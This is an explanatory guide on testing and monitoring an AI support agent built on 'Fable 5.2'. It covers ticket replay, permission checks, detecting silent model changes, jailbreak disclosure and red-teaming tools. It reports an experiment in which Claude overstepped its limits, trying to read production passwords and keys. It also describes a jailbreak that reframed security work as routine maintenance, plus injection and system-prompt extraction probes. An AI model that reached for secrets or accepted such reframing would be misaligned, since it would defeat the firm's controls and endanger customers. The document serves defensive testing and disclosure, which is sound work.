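For agents, the environment includes files and machines that change as the agent works. The team tried this with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff, using a second model to imitate the tools' responses. They gave the second model the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past responses and read-only access to network services. A judge model then mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance, compared with 11.6% without these aids.

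OpenAI's forecasts don't cover the support firm's product, because the main study left out API and business traffic. The firm has to replay its own tickets. It has an advantage over OpenAI here because it can save snapshots of its practice machines, recreate the fault each ticket describes and let the agent run real commands. It should start each replay from the original ticket, because Fable 5.2's API restricts changes to a conversation already under way.

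If the agent handles 2,000 suitable tickets without a harmful mistake, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the rate of harmful mistakes for tickets like these. That is useful evidence about accidents, but old tickets probably contain few attacks. The tester can insert an invented attack among several real tickets, so that the agent encounters it during what looks like ordinary work.

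The firm needs permission before it replays any old tickets. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf may normally use it only on that customer's documented instructions. A contract to repair laptops doesn't automatically cover testing a new model on old tickets, so the firm should add a clause on testing to its contracts. Replacing names with codes reduces the risk, but the rules still apply to the tickets while the firm keeps the originals.

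OpenAI used conversations only from people who allowed their data to improve its models, and automatically removed identifying details first. The support firm should also remove passwords, which people often paste into tickets. It should replace names with realistic invented ones, because the model might treat a ticket from "USER_001" as a test. If a customer refuses permission, the tester can write new tickets that match the real ones in type of fault, length and tone, without copying anyone's text.

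### Limits that a firm can test completely

All the tests so far measure what the agent tends to do, and they can never be complete because people can word a request in endless ways. The firm can also limit what the agent can damage, and many of those limits have a finite number of cases to test.

Suppose the agent has 12 tools, takes tickets from staff in five roles and works on four types of machine. That makes 240 combinations of tool, role and machine type. A script can try each one with the agent's own login, without calling the model, and check that the system correctly allows or refuses it. This takes minutes, and the result doesn't depend on how capable the model is, how an attacker words a ticket or whether the model detects the test.

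| Limit | A complete test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Try all 240 combinations with the agent's login | Harm through permitted actions |
| Approval steps | Send every restricted command with no approval, an expired one and one meant for another command | Whether a busy technician reads what he approves |
| Logs | Run every tool once and compare the log; try to delete entries with the agent's login | Whether anyone reads the log in time |
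| Ten tickets per user per day | File an eleventh ticket from each type of account | An attacker with several accounts |

This works only if the agent can't change its own limits. An agent with full administrator rights could give itself access to the payroll server, and the list of 240 combinations would then be of little use. The firm should give the right to change permissions only to an account that the agent can't use.

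The limits also have to hold against a model that may be very good at finding software flaws. The script shows that the payroll server refuses the agent's login, but a capable model might still get in through a flaw the script doesn't test for. Blocking the network connection between the agent and the server protects the server better than refusing the login, because the agent then can't reach a flaw there directly. Strong models therefore make it more important to keep software up to date and networks separate.

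Finally, the agent may do harm by combining steps that are harmless on their own. If it may read a folder and send email, it can leak the folder's contents without exceeding either permission. The tester should check the agent's permissions for such pairs and remove one permission from each pair wherever the product can do without it.

Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment shows why deployers have to enforce limits outside the model. In one run, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided to follow proper security practice. It then reasoned that the access controls would determine what the user was allowed to see, and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The experiment's rules blocked the attempts, but without those rules the tools would have returned the secrets.

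Across all six models, enforcing the rules had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden actions, although the study could have missed a reduction of less than about 10 points. Enforcement cut leaks of personal data by 6 to 31 points, depending on the model. Some personal data still leaked even though the researchers had checked their definitions of forbidden actions with 779 automated tests, so a firm should also search the agent's replies for planted data, such as an invented salary.

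On the ticket with the worst result in the support firm's paired test, the product tried to add a sales employee to the administrators' group in six runs out of ten. Better instructions might reduce that to one in ten, but confirming that would take many more runs. If the firm removes the agent's right to change group membership, a few direct checks will confirm that the command fails for every role and type of machine. The agent may still try, so the firm should keep counting the attempts in its logs.

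## How to notice that the model has changed

The support firm's test results describe Fable 5.2 as Anthropic served it in the weeks when the tests ran. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that a provider can alter a model's weights, hidden instructions, misuse classifiers, settings, serving software and hardware while the name in the request stays the same. A result can therefore expire in several ways:

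- The provider trains the model further, or points its name at a newer version.
- It tightens or loosens the filters.
- It serves a compressed ("quantized") copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save memory.
- A fault in its servers corrupts answers or sends requests to the wrong place.
- It retires the model and redirects requests to another one.

### Three cases from 2025 and 2026

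In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI blamed a training update that gave too much weight to short-term user approval and rolled it back within four days. The model kept its name throughout, so researchers who had tested it days earlier couldn't tell whether their findings still applied.

That August and September, Claude users complained of worse answers, and Anthropic eventually found three overlapping server faults. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of them, a routing error, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the worst-affected hour. Another corrupted the output of three models, and a compiler bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause.

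The third case began in March 2026, when users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, reported that it seemed less intelligent. According to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), many suspected that Anthropic had weakened the model to save computing power, which the company denied. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the problem to three changes: a lower default reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an added instruction to write less. None of these changes touched the API, so a firm that called it directly would not have been affected. But they did affect the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, so a support agent built with it could have suddenly become forgetful.

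### What a pinned version fixes

Pinning means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider may switch to a newer version. It prevents a planned upgrade from reaching the product unannounced, at least until the provider retires the old version.

The configuration behind a pinned model name can still change. Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent the same prompt with the same settings to six OpenAI model names over two months in 2026. They collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", codes with which OpenAI identifies the configuration that served a request. One pinned version of GPT-4.1 returned 163 different fingerprints, and the pinned name with the fewest returned 37. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes mean, so many of these differences may be harmless. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer API doesn't include it.

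### Comparing two sets of answers

A deployer can look for changes by collecting answers on two dates, or from two endpoints (the addresses to which programs send requests), and testing whether chance alone could explain the difference. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random piles and counts how often the piles differ at least as much as the original two sets did. If that happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the test flags a change. A test's power is its chance of flagging a change when there really is one.

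Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare an API with a copy of the model that the tester runs herself:

1. Choose 100 ordinary user prompts.
2. Send each prompt once to the API and 100 times to the local copy, with the same settings.
3. Score every answer by how far down the local model's list of likely next tokens its tokens stand, on average, using the logarithm of each position.
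4. Find where the API's score falls among the 100 local scores. If it is higher than 30 of them, its rank is 0.30.
5. Check whether the 100 ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should if the two models are the same. If they bunch up, raise an alarm.

The API answers cost very little because each has at most 30 tokens, but the tester also needs a machine that can produce 10,000 local answers. Zhu and colleagues measured the test's statistical power, meaning how often it detects a substitute, as the share of answers from the substitute varied from none to all. Average power was 86% to 90% for a hidden jailbreak prompt, 39% to 64% for copies compressed to 4 bits per weight, and 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies. False alarms alone would give 5%, so the method misses most mild compression. Testers also can't use it on Fable 5.2, because nobody outside Anthropic has a copy to run.

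### Prompts on which the model is undecided

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, need no local copy. At temperature zero, a model should always choose the token it scores highest. If two tokens are practically tied, tiny numerical differences between runs decide which one wins. Even a slight change to the weights can break the tie, after which the same token wins every time. The method looks for prompts with such ties, called border inputs:

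1. Send many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep five that produce more than one first token. For most commercial endpoints, finding a border input took fewer than 1,500 requests.
2. Send each of the five another 50 times and record how often each token appears.
3. At every later check, send each of the five three times and compare the results with the record.

In tests on nine small models, a changed model got a higher alarm score than an unchanged one about 90% of the time. The figure was still 87% when the change was a single step of fine-tuning. An hourly check would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes at eight of 53 commercial endpoints. In one case, the host confirmed in its changelog that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

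With only three samples per prompt, two equally likely tokens will produce three identical answers a quarter of the time. A tester who raised an alarm whenever one of the two tokens was missing would get a false alarm on at least one of her five prompts in about 76% of checks (1 − 0.75⁵). Chauvin and colleagues avoided this by averaging over the prompts and counting only shifts that lasted at least four days, so their monitoring would have missed a fault that lasted only an afternoon. They also found no border inputs at 22% of the 131 endpoints they searched. A one-token prompt is unlikely to trigger a cyber classifier, so a change to that classifier would probably go unnoticed.

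### What works without token probabilities or a temperature setting

Some cheaper methods use token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", request one token and compare the average probabilities of the most likely tokens on two dates. This detects changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, sending one request an hour costs 14 cents a year. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return token probabilities.

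Fable 5.2 offers neither token probabilities nor a temperature setting, and it hides the first words of its reasoning, but the firm can still ask it to pick a number. When models choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, they pick some options more often than others. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use this tendency in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the shares of each answer with a stored record of 1,000 answers per question. A chi-squared test on each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance separated the two sets of answers. A formula then combines the five p-values into one.

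The test distinguished 16 models from one another, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On the four models whose costs the team analysed, it was right in more than 99.5% of trials. A different model was answering in 15 of every 16 of these trials, so the figure is weak evidence about how often the test raises false alarms. Miao and colleagues substituted different models, not compressed copies of the same model, so their results don't show whether the test detects mild compression.

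| Method | What it needs | Requests per check | Cost | Usable on Fable 5.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks against a local copy | The model's weights and matching settings | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Cents, plus a suitable machine | No |
| Token probabilities | An API that returns them | 10 from each date | $0.14 a year at one request an hour | No |
| Border inputs | Temperature near zero and a visible first token | 15 | $2.20 a year, hourly | No |
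| Choice questions | Text only | 250 | $0.05 a check on Sonnet 5.5 | Probably |

Fable 5.2 costs four times as much per token as Sonnet 5.5, so a check would cost about 20 cents, or a few dollars if the model reasons at length before picking a colour.

A firm that buys access through a reseller has more reason to worry, because the reseller can profit by secretly substituting a cheaper model. The firm can run the choice questions on both the reseller's endpoint and the official one. *KBF* (2026) describes another way to compare the two, based on the limits of what each model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 honest controls, although so few controls are still consistent with a false-alarm rate of 17%. A reseller might also use the cheaper model for only some answers. To detect this, *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be odd for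 the advertised model, since an honest change of settings tends to shift all the answers together.

### Alarms, unchanged scores and danger

An alarm means the answers differ, but the reason may be trivial. Zhu and colleagues found that an older test flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and when the researchers put it back, the test's power fell from 100% to 21%. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, a changed persona or a long, neutral context made GPT-6 Sol fail the choice questions every time, though the model was the same.

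Even a real change in the weights could make the support agent safer, more dangerous or neither. The firm can't infer from a shift in Fable 5.2's favourite colour whether the agent has become more willing to hand over a payroll file. To find out, the firm has to rerun its tests of dangerous behaviour.

A model can change with little or no change in its score. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared models with their compressed copies. On a standard knowledge test, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its copy 77.8%, while Gemma 2 9B and its copy both scored 71.9%. An average can also stay level while the agent gets better at some tasks and worse at others. Anthropic spent several weeks testing the instruction to write less and saw no decline. It ran a broader set of tests only after users complained, and one of those tests showed a 3% drop.

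### A monitoring routine for the support firm

The firm should pin the most specific model version on sale, set the effort level explicitly and log which model answered each request. It should also test the model on a fixed sample every day. Full agent runs at $10 each are too expensive for this, but the firm can send the model the same 100 old tickets each day and record only the first command it proposes for each. At Fable 5.2's prices, that costs about 7 cents a ticket, or about $2,500 a year.

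She should choose tickets that the agent handles differently from one run to the next, for the same reason that border inputs work. Some should be legitimate repairs that the cyber classifier sometimes blocks, so that a change in the classifier shows up as more or fewer refusals. She should also spread the requests over the day, because a server fault may last only a few hours.

Suppose that in the first month the agent skips the identity check on 20% of these requests. On an ordinary day she should see about 20 skips in 100, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4. If she used the usual 5% level every day, she would get about 18 false alarms a year and soon start to ignore them. A better rule is to raise an alarm at 8 or fewer skips, or at 33 or more. Chance alone produces a count that extreme on 0.24% of days, or about once a year.

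This makes the alarm slower to detect small changes. If the true rate rises to 40%, the alarm has about a 94% chance of going off on the first day. If the rate rises only to 30%, the chance is 29% a day, but about 91% over a week.

Each additional measure adds false alarms. If she sets similar limits for refusals and asks the choice questions once a week at a 1% significance level, she should expect two or three false alarms a year in total. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests.

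The firm should decide in advance what each event will trigger:

| Event | What the firm reruns | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | The daily sample, the same day | $7 |
| A second alarm on the rerun, or an announced change to the filters | The 20 most dangerous agent tasks, ten times each | $2,000 |
| A new model version, or worse results on those 20 tasks | All 100 agent tasks | $12,000 |
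| A change to the firm's own instructions, manuals or tools | The permission checks and every task the change could affect | Depends on the change |
| Three months without an alarm | The 20 most dangerous tasks | $2,000 |

The last row is there because the daily sample can miss a change that affects only dangerous requests. Ristea and Mavroudis also recommend keeping some prompts private and rotating them, in case a provider tunes its model to pass the known ones. Anthropic has little reason to tune a model to pass one help desk's tests, but a dishonest reseller might.

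### How a provider could prove which model answered

Providers could replace much of this guesswork with hardware attestation. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's operator can't read or alter while it runs. The provider loads the weights and serving software into it, and the hardware computes a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. The hardware then signs a report linking the hash to a key, which the software uses to sign every answer. A customer who checks the signatures can confirm that the same model answered in June and in November without seeing its weights.

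This needn't slow the service down much. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. Total output fell by 15% when the model handled one request at a time, but by less than 3% when it handled 64 at once, which is closer to how a busy provider works. The larger obstacle is that providers have to adopt the system, publish hashes and let outsiders verify the serving software. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation doesn't protect customers from a provider that controls the entire attestation system.

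A single hash for everything would also change with every routine software patch, so the support firm still couldn't tell which changes matter. Separate hashes for the weights, the filters and the serving software would be more useful. The firm could then rerun its dangerous tasks whenever the weights or filters changed, and use the daily sample mainly to catch server faults.

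## What to do with an alarming finding

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government restricted the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Every company that had built a product on Fable 5 lost access that evening and regained it on 1 July. A tester's response to a bad result can therefore affect every company that uses the model.

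### The June 2026 Fable 5 episode

Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service and has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic what its researchers had found. On 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

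At 1 p.m. the next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a company source told Axios. A letter that afternoon barred foreign nationals anywhere, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

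Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave several Claude models code with known flaws and code with planted ones. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but it did much the same work when the researchers presented the job as ordinary maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into test scripts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

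### A bypassed safeguard and a new ability

Amazon's researchers showed that a user could get Fable 5 to do something its safeguards were meant to block. A successful bypass alone can't establish whether Fable 5 gave users a dangerous new ability, because that depends on what they could already do without it.

Anthropic therefore gave the same work to weaker models. Those that found the same flaws included Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a downloadable Chinese model. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, the small model the support firm uses to grade chat answers.

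A real bypass can be harmless because Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got requests within this margin past the classifiers but did not give access to the abilities the margin protects.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others supported it. Moussouris called the behaviour ordinary defensive work. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter against the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued other commercial and open models could reproduce the results. Their support is weaker evidence than it appears, because they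 may not have read the report. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had. The newsletter Resilient Cyber says that Amazon found the same behaviour in every leading model it tested, including its own. If so, that is better evidence than the letter, because it comes from the company that raised the alarm.

Officials had a reason to treat Fable 5 differently. One told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, a hole in Fable 5's filters matters more than the same hole in another model's because the model behind them is stronger. Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully answer this argument because it covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which Anthropic itself described as simple. Someone who used the technique on harder code might have got further. To find out,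 a tester would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find.

A source familiar with the government's thinking also accused Anthropic of overconfidence, and said the shutdown would never have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. That complaint is about Anthropic's response, and it could be fair even if the finding was minor. The critics have the better case on the finding itself, because these accounts include no example of Amazon getting something from Fable 5 that it couldn't have got from a weaker model.

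The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This reported assessment concerns the strength of the filters, not whether Amazon's technique had given anyone a new ability.

The improved classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding and debugging more often. Moussouris predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and the extra false alarms partly support her prediction. A support agent that writes repair scripts would probably have stalled more often after 1 July than before the shutdown.

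### Reproducing and comparing a finding

Suppose the support firm's tester files a ticket that reads like a routine update request. The agent finds a flaw in the practice payroll server and writes a script that exploits it, and no classifier intervenes.

She saves the complete log, restores the practice machines to their earlier state and runs the same ticket ten times. She also checks that Fable 5.2, not a fallback model, wrote the script. A colleague then tries each script on a fresh practice machine, because a model can write an exploit that looks convincing but doesn't work. If the scripts from seven of the ten runs work, she should stop there. Looking for worse examples would add little to her report, might get the firm's account suspended, and would leave the firm with additional dangerous scripts to guard.

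Next she gives the same task, tools and token limit to Haiku 4.5 and to Gemma 4, and runs an ordinary vulnerability scanner against the server. If Gemma 4 writes a working script in six runs out of ten, an attacker can get one from a free model, so the bypass has added little. If both weaker models fail every time, the finding is more worrying. But ten failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 26%, so she should give those models more runs and better prompts before she calls the ability new.

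She also needs to know whether the agent needed the exploit. If the agent's own password opens the payroll server, the firm has a permissions problem that no change to Fable 5.2 will fix.

Finally, she can compare the result with Anthropic's published list of what its cyber classifiers are meant to stop. Anthropic counts general IT administration and fixing known flaws as benign, so an agent that does either has not bypassed the classifiers. Finding flaws that other models can also find counts as low-risk, and Anthropic blocks only some of it. Developing exploits, raising one's own access rights and moving between machines count as high-risk, and Anthropic expects to block them. The tester's script belongs in the high-risk group, so she has something to report even if Gemma 4 can write it too.

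### The proposed severity scale

Software companies rate flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), but in June nothing comparable existed for jailbreaks. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a four-part Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

| Part | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
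| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt, on the first or second try |
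| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

The four scores add up to a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Graders can raise the provisional level, for instance if no fix is possible soon, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the level is CJS-0.

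Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak today would rate CJS-0 because every scanner detects the flaw.

The tester's ticket would score zero for breadth if the technique works on only one flaw. It would score high for ease, because a single ticket usually succeeds. Its discoverability score depends partly on the firm, since publishing the ticket would raise that score to the maximum. Its score for capability gain depends on her comparison with weaker models.

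The scale might not have settled the June dispute. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's finding would probably rate CJS-0. An official who thought the technique could reach Mythos-level abilities would reject the zero score behind that rating. But both sides would have known which score they disagreed about and what test might resolve it.

By November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had also proposed a CVSS-style rating, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). It is based on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four parts. The rating is still a proposal, so the firm should send the provider its evidence for each part rather than rely on a single number.

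A jailbreak's rating also doesn't account for what the deployer's own product can do. A technique that any free model can reproduce may be rated CJS-0 and still be an emergency for the support firm, because the firm's agent can run the resulting script on a hundred companies' networks.

### Limiting the product in the meantime

The firm shouldn't wait for Anthropic before protecting its customers. On the day the tester reproduces the result, it can block the agent's connection to servers like the one in the test, require a technician to approve any script the agent writes, and search old logs for similar tickets. If it finds that someone has used the technique on a customer's network, it needs to tell that customer at once.

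Moving to a weaker model may not help. It would have fewer capabilities for people to misuse, but its filters might be weaker too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reports that in a July test of four leading models, Fable 5's safeguards held, while two competitors' safeguards were each broken for under $300.

The firm still needs a second model it has already tested, because another company's finding could shut down its product. On 12 June, Fable 5 became unavailable less than five hours after the government's letter. A firm without a tested replacement would have had to choose between switching off its help desk and running customers' machines with a model it had never tried.

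### Where a firm can report a flaw

Shayne Longpre and others argued in 2025 that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Most asked for the model's name but had no standard field for its version or how the reporter accessed it, although developers need both to fix a problem. The support firm's request logs already contain these details.

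*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the providers' own channels as of August. The last row of the table comes from the FLARE-AI survey.

| Channel | Who can report | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | Unpaid; no confidentiality agreement; finders may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other affected providers |
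| Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for jailbreaks involving biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Accepted applicants | Confidentiality agreement; no outside disclosure without consent |
| Google's, Meta's and SpaceXAI's security programmes | No route for jailbreaks | Google points users to feedback tools in its products, SpaceXAI to an email address |
| CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates fixes for software flaws | Anyone, about any company's system | 13 required fields; allows anonymous reports |

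The support firm's finding fits Anthropic's cyber programme, though the firm should check that the programme covers version 5.2. OpenAI had no equivalent open channel for such a finding in August. Because Anthropic's programme for biological and chemical weapons remains closed, Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the company opened its cyber programme because of pressure after the shutdown.

A developer may not reply even if it has a channel for reporting problems. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated response. A deployer should therefore decide in advance how long to wait for a reply before going to CERT/CC.

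The US government has also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws. In June, Axios expected it to handle jailbreak reports too. Moussouris says Gold Eagle coordinates scans, checks findings and prioritises repairs in open-source software and critical infrastructure, so it may not prioritise a small firm's jailbreak.

### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a finder reports a flaw privately, the affected companies get a limited time to fix it, and the finder can then publish. CERT/CC has coordinated such disclosures for software since 1988. AI needs something similar because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models, and the finder currently has to notify each company separately.

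Longpre and colleagues built a tool for this problem, also called FLARE-AI. A reporter fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in total, and can send it to many developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The tool doesn't store reports centrally. The team tried early versions with security researchers, but hasn't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The team also leaves to future work the flaws that spread through API dependencies, which are the ones a deployer is most likely to pass on to its customers.

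*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes disclosure centres that would route reports by tag, so that Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports about Llama 3.3. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to go further by grading reports against one standard, notifying every affected developer and the relevant government bodies together, and paying finders. They distrust the present system because developers grade reports about their own models and look better if they give low grades. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly.

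Google objects that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix and so don't suit disclosure programmes. But Anthropic trained a new classifier in under three weeks, which is a counterexample for at least one narrow technique. A central collection of unfixed jailbreaks poses a harder problem because it would be valuable to attackers, a risk that Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. Confidentiality agreements reduce that risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep them for full prompts and harmful outputs but let finders describe their work in general terms after a fix.

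### What Amazon had that a small firm lacks

Amazon had researchers who could judge an exploit, and it had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. Its team could therefore run the same requests on a version with fewer safeguards, which the support firm can't do unless Anthropic verifies the firm. Amazon also trains its own models and could test those.

The larger difference was influence. Jassy could raise the finding with the White House and speak to the Treasury Secretary the same day. An email from a help-desk company would probably wait in a queue. Even Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and has contacts at several developers, says these developers dispute how severe his findings are and set the timetable for fixes themselves.

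A small firm is thus more likely to be ignored than to set off a national shutdown, and it has a better chance of being heard if a reviewer can check its report in ten minutes. The comparison with weaker models is the most useful thing to include. Ten agent runs on Haiku 4.5 cost less than $100, and from the results the reviewer can tell whether the firm has found a gap in a filter or an ability that attackers couldn't get elsewhere.

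## Shared test suites and shared testers

Writing and debugging 100 agent tasks accounts for 200 of the 305 staff hours in the support firm's budget, or about $15,000. Other companies sell help-desk agents built on the same model and need many of the same tasks. If ten of them wrote ten tasks each and shared them, each would save 180 hours of writing. Adapting the other 90 tasks at 15 minutes each would take about 23 hours, leaving each company a net saving of nearly $12,000.

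Companies can share more than tasks, and the terms depend on what they share.

| What is shared | Who pays | Who may use it | Which of the firm's questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and tests, such as Inspect and garak | Governments, companies and volunteers write them; users pay for tokens and their own time | Anyone | What the served model does for a determined user; what the product adds; whether the model has changed |
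| Results, such as published safety grades | The organiser of the test, and often the model's developer | Anyone can read them | What the served model does, mostly for users who don't try very hard |
| Testers, as in Singapore's programme | The deployer, sometimes with a subsidy | Deployers that the organisers accept | What the product adds |
| Secure access to unreleased or unfiltered models | Governments, donors and providers | A few public bodies and invited evaluators | What the underlying model can do |

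The firm most needs help with the question about the underlying model, and that row of the table is closed to it.

### Five open tools and tests

Inspect, UK AISI's free testing tool, divides a test into a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that attempts each task and a "scorer" that grades the outcome. The solver can be the firm's own agent, because Inspect can intercept the agent's requests to the model and log them. Inspect can also run the agent's commands inside a disposable container, so a destructive command does no damage.

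A companion collection, Inspect Evals, contains more than a hundred ready-made tests. The most useful one for a help desk is probably AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the emails and files an agent reads during ordinary office work, then checks whether the agent obeys them. The collection also includes Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. Fable 5.2's classifiers would probably block many of those, so the tester would again be measuring the classifiers rather than the model.

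ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) credits Inspect with speeding up the adoption of consistent safety standards worldwide. A common tool makes tests easier to repeat, but two firms can still get very different scores if they choose different token limits or graders.

Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, suits testers who prefer assembling tests to programming them. A "recipe" combines a dataset, a prompt template and a metric, and a "cookbook" is a set of recipes. A "connector" links these to a model or product. IMDA refers readers of its starter kit to Moonshot for the tests the kit describes.

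Nvidia's garak works like a vulnerability scanner. Each "probe" sends prompts designed to cause one kind of failure, for instance by hiding an instruction in encoded text or trying to extract the system prompt. A "detector" checks the answers, and garak reports a failure rate for each probe. It can send prompts to any web service that accepts text, including the firm's ticket form. Many of the probes are published jailbreaks that providers have had time to block, so a scan that finds no failures mostly shows that known attacks no longer work.

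Petri, the Anthropic tool that AuditBench's investigator used, tests a target model with two other models, an auditor and a judge. The tester describes a scenario in a few sentences, such as "a user claims to be covering for the finance director and wants the payroll file". The auditor plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target calls. The judge then scores the transcript. Since the auditor invents the tool results, the tester doesn't need a practice network. But she learns only what the target would try to do, not whether the firm's real permissions would allow it.

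AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of harm, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, defamation and bad medical advice. The first full version, from December 2024, had about 24,000 prompts, half of which MLCommons keeps hidden for official tests. A group of models judges the answers and gives the system one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent". A system earns the top grade if it gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, which still allows 11 in a test of 12,000. AI Verify Foundation has also presented a Chinese-language version. An AILuminate grade is useful for choosing a model for a public chatbot but provides almost no evidence about an agent that runs commands.

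### What eight people can run in a week

The tester could try most of these in five days. The costs below are based on Fable 5.2's prices and an assumed 20,000 input and 2,000 output tokens for each AgentDojo case, and 1,000 input and 2,000 output tokens (mostly reasoning) for each single prompt.

| Day | Test | Cost of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Connect the agent to Inspect and run 20 of the firm's own tickets | $200 |
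| Tuesday | The 629 attack cases from AgentDojo's original release, with the firm's instructions added | $150 |
| Wednesday | 500 garak prompts, five times each, with the same instructions | $220 |
| Thursday | 20 Petri conversations of 30 turns about payroll files, access rights and antivirus software | $270 |
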